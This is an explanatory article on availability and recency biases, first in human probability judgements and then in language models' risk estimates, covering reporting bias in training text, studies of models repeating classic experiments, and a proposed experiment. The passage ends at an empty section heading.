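# Availability and Recency Distortions in the Probability Judgements of Language Models

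## Availability and recency in people, and what counts as a distortion in a model

The availability heuristic is a mental shortcut in which a person judges how frequent or probable something is by how easily examples come to mind. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named it in 1973. Someone who has just read about a plane crash may think flying is more dangerous than they thought the day before, although one more crash hardly changes the accident statistics. The related recency effect is the tendency to give extra weight to the latest item in a list or run of events.

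Availability and recency matter for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because people ask these programs how likely things are. Patients ask about symptoms, investors ask about defaults, and researchers compare models with human forecasters on elections and wars. The models learn from text that people wrote, and people write much more about murder than about diabetes, so the models may overestimate deaths from murder relative to deaths from diabetes. Testing this takes care, partly because the human findings are less solid than their fame suggests, and partly because nothing in a model clearly corresponds to an example "coming to mind".

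### The original experiments

*Availability* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1973) starts from an old law of memory, that repetition strengthens associations. People who use the availability heuristic reason in reverse, inferring that something is common because the association is strong or examples come to mind quickly. The inference is usually sound, since common things are easier to recall than rare ones. It fails when something other than frequency makes the examples easy to recall.

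On this account, people need only sense how easy recall would be, without actually recalling anything. To check that people have this sense, the two psychologists gave 28 volunteers seven seconds to guess how many members of a category, such as flowers or Russian novelists, they could list in two minutes. Across 16 categories, the guesses correlated at 0.93 with the numbers that volunteers actually listed.

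In the best-known experiment, Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of the letters K, L, N, R and V appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words, ignoring words of one or two letters. It is easier to think of words that begin with K than words with K in third place, such as "ask" and "like". All five letters are more common in third place, and K appears there about twice as often as in first place. Yet 105 of the 152 people chose first place for most of the letters, and the median estimate favoured it by two to one for every letter. In a variant of the task, paying people for accuracy made no difference.

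Another experiment used recorded lists of 39 names, read out at one every two seconds. Some lists held 19 very famous women and 20 less famous men, and others reversed the sexes. People who tried to write down the names afterwards recalled on average 12.3 of the 19 famous ones and 8.4 of the 20 others. A separate group of 99 people judged whether the list had contained more men or more women. The two groups of names differed by only one, so a small bias could change the answer, but 80 of the 99 people erred in the same direction, choosing the sex with the famous names even though it was the smaller group.

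The answers to all these tasks can be checked by counting. In the last part of the 1973 paper, Tversky and Kahneman discuss events that can't be counted in that way, such as whether a particular couple will divorce or a particular patient will attempt suicide. They describe a clinician who remembers suicidal patients better than depressed patients who never attempted suicide, and who therefore overestimates the risk in the next case. The example is plausible, but they offer it as an illustration, without data. Almost all forecasting questions are of this kind, so the part of the theory that matters most to forecasters initially had the least experimental support.

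### Causes of death, and two challenges

*Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) compared people's judgements with mortality statistics. The researchers drew 106 pairs from a list of 41 causes of death. They asked 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, which cause in each pair was more likely to kill a randomly chosen American in the next year, and how many times more likely. Stroke killed 85% more people than all accidents together, yet only 20% of the students chose it. On average, the students judged road accidents 356 times as deadly as diabetes, when the true ratio was 1.4. The researchers also counted the deaths reported in 184 days of the local newspaper and found 9.6 homicides for every suicide, although suicide killed more Americans.

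The study found two separate errors, which later writers often merge. People overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones, whatever the cause. They also gave higher estimates for some causes than for others with the same true frequency. Estimates were relatively high for floods, tornadoes, accidents and cancer, and relatively low for diabetes, asthma and heart disease. Only the second error looks like availability. The researchers suggested that the first occurs because people pick a middling number and adjust it too little. Even the second pattern had exceptions, since people underestimated deaths from lightning, although these are dramatic.

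The researchers told 30 students that people tend to overestimate how often memorable and well-publicised deaths occur, and asked them to guard against this. The students did no better than a group without the warning. Another group saw earlier participants' wrong answers, along with an explanation of why they were probably wrong, and tried to improve on them. About 54% of their answers came closer to the truth, compared with 52% for people who saw the same wrong answers without the explanation.

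In *Are Judgments of the Positional Frequencies of Letters Systematically Biased*, Sedlmeier, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1998) began by objecting to the choice of letters in the original letter study. Twelve of the twenty English consonants are more common as the first letter of a word than as the third. Someone who knew only this general pattern would misjudge all five of the original letters without recalling any words.

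Their second complaint was that nobody had defined "ease" precisely, so they measured it in two ways, by number and by speed. For each of 13 letters, German students wrote down as many words as they could in ten seconds with the letter in first or second place. Others said one such word aloud as fast as possible. For every letter, words came at least as easily for the first position as for the second on both measures, although the true share of first-place appearances ranged from 10% for C to 99% for G. If people judge by availability, they should hardly ever rate the second position as more common.

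Across three studies, 581 students did favour it, mostly where they should have. Their estimates followed the true order of the letters but were too close to 50%. Moving each true percentage 70% of the way to 50% fitted the estimates well. By this rule, R, with a true percentage of about 20%, should get an estimate of about 41%, and G should get an estimate of about 65%. The pattern held even when students had just spent a minute and a half per letter listing words, which should have encouraged them to judge by what they had recalled.

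This conclusion is open to some objections. The studies were in German and compared first place with second, and readers see letters so often that letters may be a poor test of a memory shortcut. But Sedlmeier and colleagues cite a study in English by Peter White in which most people chose correctly for eight of ten consonants, including N, R and V from the original five. The letter task is popular, but it is weak evidence for the heuristic.

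The causes-of-death result went longer without a serious check. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, noted that Lichtenstein and colleagues had never tested their claim about dramatic deaths statistically, and did so. Pachur ranked the causes by true frequency, by media coverage and by people's estimates, then measured how far the second and third rankings departed from the first. Three datasets included all three measures: an American one from 1978, a German one from 2005 and a Swiss one from 2012. In the media, dramatic causes such as tornadoes ranked about ten places too high relative to quiet ones such as diabetes, on a list of 41. In people's estimates the difference was little more than one place. A Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit models with and without an effect, favoured no difference in the estimates by about seven to one. The 1978 data alone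 favoured a difference by about eight to one, but neither of the later datasets favoured one.

Pachur's subtitle, "biased media, but unbiased minds", is a little stronger than the full data support. When Pachur added eight more datasets that had people's estimates but no measure of coverage, the Bayes factors still favoured no effect but were no longer conclusive. A finer measure, based on 250 people's ratings of how dramatic each death was, then showed a small effect with a credible interval that excluded zero. Ranks also hide errors in the size of people's estimates if the order of the causes stays the same.

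There is very strong evidence that newspapers over-report dramatic deaths. People also overestimate how common rare things are and underestimate how common frequent things are, for both letters and causes of death, but this error can be explained without availability. The famous-names result stands because neither challenge applies to it. The claim that lurid news distorts people's sense of which deaths are common has lost most of its support.

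In all three datasets, people's estimates tracked the number of deaths from each cause that they could recall among people they knew. Pachur infers that people discount examples from the news because they know where those examples came from, which would explain the missing link. A language model has no relatives or neighbours, and nearly everything it learned about death came from text, so the human result gives little reassurance about the model.

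### Ease of recall and content of recall

The phrase "come to mind" is also ambiguous. In the famous-names experiment, people may have judged by how easy the famous names felt to recall, or by the names they recalled, more of which were famous. If only the second happens, the heuristic is close to a truism, since people always judge from whatever they have recalled.

Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1990), in *Ease of Retrieval as Information*, tested whether people judge by what they recall or by how easily they recall it. They asked forty women at a German university to describe either six or twelve occasions on which they had behaved assertively, or else unassertively, and then to rate their own assertiveness on ten-point scales. Six examples were easy to find and twelve were hard. Women who described twelve assertive episodes rated themselves less assertive on average than those who described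 six (5.2 against 6.3), even though they had recalled more evidence of assertiveness. Among women who described unassertive episodes, the average was higher after twelve than after six (6.2 against 5.2). The women seem to have taken the difficulty of finding examples as a sign that such behaviour was not typical of them.

The crossover in that small experiment just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but it was significant in a second experiment with 158 students. Winkielman, Schwarz and Belli (1998) describe a third experiment in which participants could blame distracting music for the difficulty of recall. These participants relied on how much they had recalled, and rated themselves more assertive after recalling twelve episodes than after recalling six.

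The ease-of-retrieval effect is in doubt. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021), a critic's blog post, reports that the only registered replication (one whose researchers filed their plan in advance) failed to support the effect, and concludes that it has no empirical support at all. This is one critic's view of a large literature, but the feeling of ease, which was the original core of the theory, now looks less secure than the simpler idea that a lopsided sample of examples produces a lopsided judgement. The simpler idea is also the one that applies to a language model.

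### Vividness, emotional charge and recency

Tversky and Kahneman close their paper with everyday cases that later writers have tended to conflate. After a driver passes an overturned car, accidents seem more likely for a while because the example is recent. A film about a nuclear war that starts by accident makes such a war seem more likely because the example is both vivid and recent. People dwell on winning the sweepstakes or dying in a plane crash because so much depends on the outcome, and this makes the outcome easier to imagine. In that last case the effect comes from the emotional charge, even if the person has never seen an example.

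Vividness is how concrete, dramatic or emotionally charged a description is, apart from how much evidence it carries. An experimenter can vary emotional charge alone. "A child drowned there" upsets most readers with almost no detail, while a full page on the repair of a gutter is concrete but upsets few. Suppose a researcher asks a model about street crime, once with an annual rate in the prompt and once with an account of a stabbing outside the station last night. The second version is more concrete, more upsetting and more recent, and it also carries different evidence. If the answer changes, the researcher can't tell which of these four differences caused it. To measure the effect of one feature, the researcher can compare the answers to a pair of control and treatment prompts, two versions of a question that differ only in that feature.

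The most recent item can be the one that is last in the prompt, newest by date, or last in a series of numbers. One item is often all three, as June is in a table of monthly sales that runs from January to June. But if a program lists ten news articles with the newest first, a model that relies more on the end of its prompt will rely more on the oldest news.

Extra weight on the latest item is not always a mistake either. Yesterday's poll deserves more weight than one from last spring, but the latest toss of a fair coin deserves no extra weight. The evidence on how people judge hazards is also mixed. Lichtenstein and colleagues cite field surveys by geographers in which people judged floods and droughts more accurately when the last major one was recent. But Tversky and Kahneman quote one of those geographers, Robert Kates, on flood plain residents who seemed to treat the floods they had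 recently been through as the worst that could happen.

### How a language model arrives at a probability

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token, selects one and adds it to the text. Availability or recency could affect an answer such as "about 15%" at several points in this process.

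A language model is first pretrained to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. Training adjusts billions of internal numbers until the model predicts well, and any death rates it learns at this stage come from that text. The text mentions events as often as people write about them, which can be far from how often they happen (a mismatch known as reporting bias). But the collection also includes mortality tables, epidemiology textbooks and articles about the availability heuristic, so it contains the correct rates as well as crime reports.

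Post-training then turns the pretrained model into an assistant that follows instructions. Human raters or automatic graders score its answers, and further training makes the kinds of answers that score well more likely. This training could reduce a distortion, for instance if graders reward answers that begin with a general rate. It could also create one if raters prefer answers that take a user's frightening story seriously, because the model could then learn to give higher risk estimates whenever a story is frightening.

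After training, a model's internal numbers normally stay fixed while people use it, but the text it receives varies. The prompt contains the question and anything the user adds, such as an account of a neighbour's burglary or a friend's bad reaction to a vaccine. Many forecasting systems also use retrieval, in which software searches for documents, such as news articles, and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. Because editors choose which events to cover and the search engine then selects from the published articles, retrieval can introduce reporting bias a second time.

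Most current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and this stage is the most like human recall. If a model lists four past coups while working on a question about a coup, those cases become part of the text it uses to generate everything that follows. The years without coups, which it did not list, have no such influence.

Finally, the model produces a number, which is distinct from the token probabilities used to generate it. Asked for the chance of a recession, a model might give the token "20" a probability of 0.6 and "30" a probability of 0.2. These are the probabilities that it will write each number, not its estimates of the chance of a recession. If a researcher asks the same question many times, the answers will vary accordingly. A single answer is therefore poor evidence of the model's judgement, and careful experiments average over many.

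This sequence does not include what Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017) call the accessibility experience, the feeling of ease with which a person retrieves something from memory. An experimenter can ask people about that feeling, or lead them to attribute it to the music, as in the assertiveness studies. For a model, researchers have to work with quantities that they can measure from outside.

| Stand-in for ease of recall | How to measure it | Main weakness |
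|---|---|---|
| Frequency in the training text | Count mentions of the event in the collection, or in a public substitute where the developer keeps the collection secret | A raw count mixes reports of single cases with statistics about them |
| Share of examples | Ask the model for examples many times and record how many are of each kind | The shares shift with the wording of the request |
| Token probability of an example | Read off the probability the model gives to the words that name it | Long or unusual names score low even when the event is familiar, and some providers hide these figures |
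| Presence and place in the prompt | Set it directly, by adding, removing or moving a case | It gives no information about what the model absorbed in training |

The second row is close to the measure by number that Sedlmeier and colleagues used. Their measure by speed has no good counterpart, because a model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token whether the word is obvious or obscure. Their warning that availability has to be measured separately from the judgements it is supposed to explain still applies. A study that only finds a model's estimate too high and attributes the error to availability has skipped that step.

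### Distortion and reference values

A distortion is a systematic gap between a stated probability and a reference value, caused by availability or recency. Random variation between runs does not count. The reference value is the answer a researcher compares the judgement with, and it can be one of three kinds.

The simplest standard for checking a probability judgement is a recorded frequency, such as the official count of deaths from each cause or a tally of letters in a large body of text. These records have faults. Lichtenstein and colleagues, for example, suspected that the official figures undercounted suicide. Recorded frequencies also work only for kinds of event that have happened many times.

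The second kind is a Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows by Bayes' rule from a starting probability and a piece of evidence. It shows exactly how far one new case should move an estimate if the researcher has fixed every number in the problem, as with balls drawn from an urn of known contents, but in real questions some of those numbers are usually unknown.

Neither of these reference values works for one-off events. Tversky and Kahneman conceded that the true probability of a unique event is unknowable, but held that we can still know the direction in which a heuristic pushes judgements. Sedlmeier and colleagues are more sceptical. They argue that many supposed biases largely disappear when people are asked for a frequency ("how many out of 100?") instead of the probability of a single event, and they cite experiments in which the share of participants making one famous error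 fell from over 80% to under 20%. Both positions leave room for the third kind of reference value, the outcomes of many resolved questions. We can't tell whether 20% was the right probability for one election, but if a model gives 20% to 500 different events, we can count how many of them happened.

Even an experiment with control and treatment prompts needs a reference value to show whether a shift in the answer is a distortion. Suppose a model answers 10% to a plain question and 16% once the prompt includes a recent, vivid case. If the reference value is 12%, the answer has gone from slightly low to clearly high, which is a distortion. If the reference value is 20%, the case has brought the answer closer to the truth.

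The cause is the hardest part to establish. Estimates that shrink towards the middle, as human estimates of letter and death frequencies do, will be too high for every rare event. A researcher who tests a model only on tornadoes, shark attacks and terrorism will find overestimates and may well attribute them to availability. Adding dull events of about the same rarity tests this explanation. If the model overestimates those just as much, drama and memorability are not the cause.

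### The Brier score and calibration

Where the reference is a set of resolved questions, researchers mostly rely on two measures. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes, with an outcome coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For N forecasts f with outcomes o:

Brier score = [(f₁ − o₁)² + (f₂ − o₂)² + … + (f_N − o_N)²] / N

Suppose a model gives 80%, 30% and 10% to three events, and only the first happens. The squared differences between forecast and outcome are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.01, and their mean is about 0.047. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 whatever happens.

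A forecaster is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about one in five of the events it gives 20% happen. Suppose a model gives 20% to each of 200 events, half of them dramatic (attacks, crashes, coups) and half dull (routine votes, small changes in a price index). If 10 of the dramatic events and 30 of the dull ones happen, the overall rate is exactly 20%, and a check on the whole set would find perfect calibration. Yet the model gave the dramatic events twice their observed frequency and the dull ones two thirds of theirs. The error appears only if the researcher separates the dramatic events from the dull ones before counting.

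## Events written about more often than they happen

A model could learn to overrate dramatic events during pretraining, because such events take up more of the training text than their frequency justifies. Lichtenstein and colleagues found this mismatch on a small scale in one local newspaper. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, found it in about a trillion words of web text and called it reporting bias.

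Some software collects general knowledge by reading, on the assumption that a claim is more likely to be true the more often it appears. One such program learned almost a million times that a person may have eyes, and fewer than 1,600 times that a person may have a spleen. In a collection of web text from about 2006, "murdered" appears 2.8 million times, "breathed" 725,000 times and "hugged" 610,000 times.

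Their travel figures are closer to the questions people put to forecasters. They compare American crash statistics for 2006 with counts of phrases such as "plane crash" and "motorcycle accident". The last column here shows the number of mentions divided by the number of crashes.

| Vehicle | Crashes | Miles travelled per crash | Mentions in web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 387,562 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
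| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 122,209 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Aeroplane | 83 | 79,746,988 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

Motorcycle crashes outnumbered plane crashes by more than 1,200 to one, yet plane crashes got over twice as many mentions. Mentions per crash are only a rough measure, since web text also covers crashes abroad, in earlier years and in films. A plane crash can kill hundreds of people, so the gap in mentions per death would be smaller.

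Gordon and Van Durme give two reasons for the mismatch. People leave out what their listeners already take for granted, so they don't describe someone as "the man with two legs". They also write more about what matters to them, so a report on a forest fire mentions the houses and the people killed but not the chipmunks.

The direction of the bias depends on the kind of writing. *Hollywood's misrepresentation of death* (2024) compared film deaths listed on a fan website with American mortality statistics for ten major causes, and found that films strongly over-represent suicide. But in the 1978 newspaper count, suicide got too little coverage relative to homicide. Training data includes both news and film plots, so researchers have to count mentions rather than assume that every grim event is over-represented.

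### From mentions to an estimate

Pretraining on next-word prediction turns word frequencies in the training text into probabilities. Suppose the text contains many sentences that begin "He died in a" and then name a type of crash. The model's average prediction error on these sentences is lowest when the probability it gives "plane" equals the fraction of them that continue with "plane". This probability estimates how often writers use the word there, which is a poor guide to how often planes crash.

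If a user asks how many Americans die in plane crashes each year, the model has to produce a number, and the most useful training text is a sentence that states it. If the model can reproduce that sentence, the thousands of crash stories may not matter. Otherwise, it has to estimate the number from other text about the topic, including stories about single cases, words such as "common" and "rare", and figures for similar events. How often an event is mentioned could then affect the estimate, but pretraining doesn't guarantee that it will.

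In an invented example, event A happens 1,000 times a year and event B happens 100 times. Writers mention each A once and each B fifty times on average, so the year's text contains 1,000 mentions of A and 5,000 of B. A model that estimated frequency only by counting mentions would judge B to be five times as common as A when A is ten times as common as B, an error in the ratio by a factor of 50.

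### A test for the effect of mentions

Few models are likely to follow the mentions entirely or ignore them entirely, so the useful quantity is the weight they carry. A researcher can estimate it by asking a model how often many different events happen and fitting this equation to the answers:

log E = a + b log T + c log M

E is the model's estimate for an event, T is its true frequency and M is the number of times the training text mentions it. A model that tracked the truth would have b = 1 and c = 0, and one that followed only the number of mentions would have b = 0 and c = 1. The distortion is a positive c, meaning that when two events are equally frequent, the model gives a higher estimate to the one with more mentions.

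In the invented example, with b = 0.8 and c = 0.2, the model would judge A to be about 4.6 times as common as B. This puts the two events in the right order, but the ratio is less than half the true one. With b = 0.4 and c = 0.6, the model would judge them about equally common.

The equation also separates availability from the general shrinking of estimates towards the middle. If r is the number of mentions per occurrence, then M = T × r, and the equation becomes log E = a + (b + c) log T + c log r. Only c measures how much heavier coverage raises the estimate for events of the same frequency. A model with b = 0.7 and c = 0 would overestimate rare events and underestimate common ones, but it would overestimate tornadoes no more than equally rare events that get little coverage.

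The main difficulty is that common things also tend to get more mentions, so T and M are correlated. If the correlation between their logarithms is 0.9, the standard errors of b and c are about 2.3 times as large as they would be with unrelated predictors. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), a study of models on rare diseases, reports that prevalence goes together with fame and with frequency in pretraining, and does not claim to separate them. The study could not count mentions in the training text, so it compared diseases that had equal numbers of cases in its own collection. The gap between prevalence groups fell only from 0.159 to 0.151, which limits how much of it exposure could explain but does not rule exposure out.

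*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) deals with a similar pair of predictors. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse at counting the words or letters in a list as the correct count got larger, but larger numbers are also generally rarer in text. Accuracy followed the number's frequency in a sample of web text more closely than its size (for GPT-4 counting words, the correlations were 0.84 and 0.70). The researchers also compared numbers of similar size but different frequency. A study of risks could similarly compare events that happen about equally often but get very different amounts of coverage.

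Less obviously, errors in the official record can make an accurate model look distorted. If the record undercounts an event but writers mention it in proportion to its real frequency, the model's estimates will seem to follow the mentions, and the researcher will find a positive c.

### Colours and unlikely events

Some of the early evidence on reporting bias in language models comes from colours, where the answers are easy to check. In English books, "green banana" is more than four times as frequent as "yellow banana", because writers have little reason to mention that a banana is yellow. In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) asked crowd workers how often each of 521 objects comes in each of eleven colours. They compared the answers with how often colour phrases appear in books and with the predictions of GPT-2, RoBERTa and ALBERT, three families of small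 models from 2019 and 2020.

For objects with one typical colour, such as carrots, the colour mentioned most often in the books matched people's choice only 44% of the time. The best model of each family scored between 34% and 43%, so none did better than simple counting. Overall, the models' colour rankings agreed more closely with the text than with people. The models had copied the bias, although these figures do not show that they made it worse. The claim that models amplify the bias comes from a 2020 study by Shwartz and Choi, who repeated Gordon and Van Durme's comparisons on models of that generation and found that the models overestimated rare events and actions.

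Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, ran the colour test on much larger models. With five worked examples in the prompt, OpenAI's largest GPT-3 model named the right colour for 82% of single-colour objects, and Google's largest PaLM model did so for 81%. Across all 521 objects, agreement with people rose from 0.25 in the smallest GPT-3 model to 0.62 in the largest. Agreement with the book counts rose from 0.42 to 0.57, then slipped to 0.56. Larger models matched the text's bias more closely up to a point, after which they kept improving without matching it any better.

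The improvement depended on the prompt. Without worked examples, the largest GPT-3 still agreed more with the book counts (0.65) than with people (0.43), and so did the largest PaLM. This suggests that a model can have learned the right answer and still give one that matches the text when the question is unclear.

Large models may have learned the true colours from indirect evidence. Gordon and Van Durme had pointed out that writers reveal what is normal without stating it. "Both my legs hurt" implies that people have two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break. Text about dangers has similar clues, such as when a reporter calls a shark attack "rare". Liu and colleagues add that the true colour may appear in longer passages, which counts of two- and three-word phrases miss.

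Colours are a limited guide to risks, because risks are a matter of degree. In a 2022 study of event knowledge, Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues compared the probabilities that models gave to pairs of sentences that swapped who did what to whom. The models almost always gave the possible version a higher probability than the impossible one, such as a teacher buying a laptop rather than a laptop buying a teacher. They were less consistent when both versions were possible but one was unlikely, such as a boy tutoring his nanny. Reporting bias may be one reason, since impossible events hardly appear in text, while people write about unlikely ones because they are unusual. Forecasters mostly have to tell likely events from unlikely ones, which these models did less consistently.

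Current models are far more capable than the ones tested in these studies, so the scores are out of date. The studies are still useful because they show that a model can reproduce reporting bias and that larger models can show less of it.

### Training frequency, stored facts and shortcut answers

*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) studied how the frequency of simple facts in training text affects the way a model stores them. For some kinds of fact, a single linear transformation (a multiplication plus an offset) links the two halves. For example, the same transformation converts the model's internal numbers for "France" into those for "Paris" and works for most other countries and their capitals. In three open models, the transformation worked better the more often the two halves of a fact appeared together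 in the training text, with a correlation of 0.82.

In OLMo-7B, whose training data is public, the transformation became reliable once the two halves had appeared together about 1,000 times on average. The researchers also used measurements of the model's internals to estimate how often a name had appeared in training, and came within a factor of ten about 70% of the time. Mention counts therefore leave traces inside a model, but the study did not address whether the model uses those traces when it estimates how often something happens.

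Exposure to a term in training also affects accuracy. *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) tested how well models expand the abbreviations that doctors use in patient notes. Accuracy correlated with the estimated number of times an abbreviation and its meaning appeared in the training text (between 0.56 and 0.72, depending on the model). Those counts did not always match how often the abbreviations appear in hospital notes, so a model could be weak on a term that doctors use often. The larger models did reasonably well even on terms with few training examples.

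A model that has learned a fact may still give a more familiar answer. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, although the car has to get there too, because text so often links short distances with walking. The researchers used a collection of word associations to write 500 everyday questions, each with a tempting wrong answer of this kind. Gemini got 3.6% wrong, GPT 8.8%, Claude 16.2% and DeepSeek 36.4%. In a second test, models had to pick which of two similar scientists fitted a description. Models made many of the errors despite correctly answering separate questions about the relevant facts.

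Hu and colleagues explain this with a theorem. Roughly, the odds of the shortcut answer over the correct one are at least the ratio of their frequencies in pretraining, multiplied by the ratio of the model's confidence in each once it has taken that path. The proof assumes that nothing else in the prompt shifts these odds. If that always held, a model would choose a shortcut twenty times as frequent as the correct answer at least about 95% of the time. The observed error rates are much lower, even on questions written to elicit the shortcut, so the wording of a question evidently counteracts much of the effect of frequency. The researchers claim only that the assumption holds in some cases. They also did not count how often the associations appeared in the models' training data, so the link to frequency remains an inference.

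A model making the analogous error in risk estimates could recite the annual number of homicides but would still treat homicide as a leading cause of death when asked indirectly. This prediction still has to be tested, because the study's questions were about choices and names.

### Models' own estimates of risk

No published study seems to have asked language models how often people die from particular causes, or how often particular crimes or disasters happen, and compared the answers with statistics while accounting for how often each is mentioned. The closest work is on disease. In *Evaluating the Accuracy of Responses by Large Language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4 and Google Bard 21 questions in late 2023 about how many Americans have, or newly develop, high blood pressure, diabetes, laryngeal cancer or the nerve disease ALS. They counted an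 answer as accurate if it was within 10% of the best published figure.

ChatGPT-4 was accurate in 76% of its answers, Bard in 50% and ChatGPT-3.5 in 45%. All three did better on the two common diseases than on the two rare ones, by 73% to 15% for ChatGPT-3.5 and 82% to 70% for ChatGPT-4. But the study reports only whether answers were accurate, and testing for availability requires knowing the direction of the errors. A model that underestimated the probability of ALS would get the same score as one that overestimated it. Four diseases are also too few to compare heavily covered illnesses with neglected ones.

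Two studies from 2024 counted mentions, but they were about who gets a disease rather than how common it is. In *Cross-Care*, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024) counted how often 89 diseases appear near words for race and gender in the Pile, a public training collection. They then measured the probability that models assigned to sentences of the form "[disease] patients are usually [group] in America". For 15 of the diseases, they also had official American survey figures.

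In models trained only on the Pile, the ranking of groups had almost no correlation with the official figures, whatever the model's size. It usually matched the counts in the Pile better, especially for gender. But the racial group ranked first often differed between the models and the Pile, and larger models followed the Pile's gender pattern less closely. None of the widely used models tested, such as Llama 3, had a correlation above 0.35 with the official figures. Neither post-training nor further training on medical text brought the Llama 2 models closer to them.

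*Seeds of Stereotypes* (Hansen, Andersen and colleagues, 2024) found a similarly loose link for 18 diseases. In its web text, 46% of the racial terms near disease names were counted as referring to Black people, who make up about 12% of the American population. Some of that excess may come from "black" used as a colour. GPT-4's example patients over-represented Black people even more than the text did, most clearly for conditions such as high blood pressure and lupus. For tuberculosis, GPT-4 produced too many Hispanic patients even though the text mentioned them too rarely.

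That last result could not occur if mention counts fully determined a model's output. It fits a model that combines many associations, such as those between ethnicity, poverty and illness, which is one of the explanations Hansen and colleagues suggest. Knowing that the text over-reports something is therefore not enough to predict whether the model will overestimate it, or by how much.

### Official statistics in the training text

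The most serious reason to doubt that reporting bias distorts models' risk estimates is that the training text also contains the correct figures. A mortality table gives the number of deaths from diabetes, so a model that has learned the table can use that number instead of relying on stories. Zhu and colleagues' results partly support this, since ChatGPT-4 was within 10% on four out of five questions about common diseases. Merullo and colleagues also found that a fact need not appear often for a model to learn it. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, although star and constellation had appeared together only about 21 times on average.

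This argument is persuasive for figures that agencies publish every year, but weaker for most of the questions that matter to forecasters and worried users. No table gives the chance that burglars will target a particular street this winter, or that a small airline will have a fatal crash within two years. Here a model has to choose a relevant general rate and adjust it, and reporting bias could affect both steps. The scientist questions also show that a model can give a fact correctly in isolation but fail to use it in a comparison.

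The official figures also complicate any test. The training text probably includes the causes-of-death study and many articles about it, so a model could answer the study's questions from memory and repeat its finding that people overestimate dramatic deaths. The text may also repeat famous errors, because the reporting of statistics can itself be biased, with a homicide statistic appearing in hundreds of alarming articles and an asthma statistic in a single table.

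### An experiment that would settle the question

It makes sense to start with an open model with public training data, such as OLMo, because researchers can count how often the data mentions an event rather than estimate it. Merullo and colleagues have released a tool that counted about 10,000 terms in roughly two trillion tokens, using 900 processors for about a day. The list of events could include about 120 causes of death, crimes, disasters and diseases that have good records of how often they happen. It should have both dramatic and dull events at every level of frequency, and as many pairs as possible that happen equally often but get very different amounts of coverage. The researchers would count descriptions of single cases separately from mentions that give statistics.

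They would then ask the model about each event in two ways, with web search switched off. First they would ask for a figure that agencies publish, such as annual deaths in the whole country. Then they would ask for a figure the model has to work out, such as expected deaths in a town of 40,000 people over three years. The researchers could calculate the correct answer to the second question from detailed records or from national rates for people of the same ages. They would ask each question many times in fresh conversations, take the median answer and fit the regression separately for the two types of question.

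*CogBias* (2026), a set of tests for cognitive biases in language models, includes availability tests that draw on research about memorable hazards such as plane crashes and homicides. Their templates change how easy an event is to retrieve while holding its true frequency constant, so they test how a model responds to a change in the question. They would not show whether the model's unprompted estimate of homicide deaths is too high.

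Running the same questions on a commercial model would be harder, because researchers would have to count mentions in a public substitute for its training text. Errors in those counts would tend to pull the estimated weight on mentions towards zero, so an estimate of zero would be weak evidence that the distortion is absent. In OLMo, the most important comparison is between questions whose answers are published figures and questions whose answers the model has to work out. If mentions of single cases had no weight for the first kind and a clearly positive weight for the second, then official statistics would be preventing the distortion only where the model could repeat them.

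## Classic availability experiments repeated on language models

Counting mentions across a whole training collection is a large job, so most researchers have instead given language models the questions that psychologists once gave people and compared the answers. Most of this work dates from 2023 and 2024 and used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT at the time. Both are now several generations old, so their scores are out of date. The experiments still matter because people cite them as evidence that models do or do not share the availability heuristic, and because two of them reached opposite results for GPT-4.

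### Opposite results for GPT-4

*A Warning for AI Biases at Work* reports six preregistered experiments with 40,000 separate conversations. One experiment tested availability. The others tested anchoring (the pull of an arbitrary starting number), representativeness (judging by resemblance to a stereotype) and three biases in how people value choices and prices. In each conversation, the researchers told the model to take the role of a research participant, then gave it a close copy of a published experiment. They ran each condition 1,000 times on the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

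GPT-4 gave the biased answer in 93.2% of the availability trials and GPT-3.5 in 19%. On representativeness, the figures were 98.7% and 8.5%, so the more capable model did far worse on both. GPT-4's answers also varied less than GPT-3.5's in all six experiments. The researchers warn that users may trust a wrong answer more if they get it every time.

In half of the conversations, the prompt included a two-sentence instruction meant to make the model correct its own bias. The instruction affected the two models' availability answers differently, and the difference was statistically significant. But the write-up does not include the instruction's wording or the size or direction of the effect, so this result shows at most that the same short instruction may work differently on two models from one company.

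In March and April 2024, Pantana, Castello and Torre, in *Examining Cognitive Biases in ChatGPT 3.5 and 4*, got nearly the reverse. Instead of the classic question about letter positions, they asked whether "yes" or "no" is the more common word. They asked each model 56 times, in a fresh chat each time, 27 times in Italian, 18 in Spanish and 11 in English. They also asked 56 native speakers of the three languages, in person or by phone, and told them to give the first answer that came to mind. "No" counted as correct because it was the more frequent word in all six text collections they checked. GPT-4 chose it 98.2% of the time (55 of 56 runs), GPT-3.5 21.4% of the time and the people 41.1% of the time.

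GPT-4 was almost always wrong about availability in one study and almost always right in the other. Both figures can be accurate because the studies used different questions, neither of which measures availability well.

### What the two questions measured

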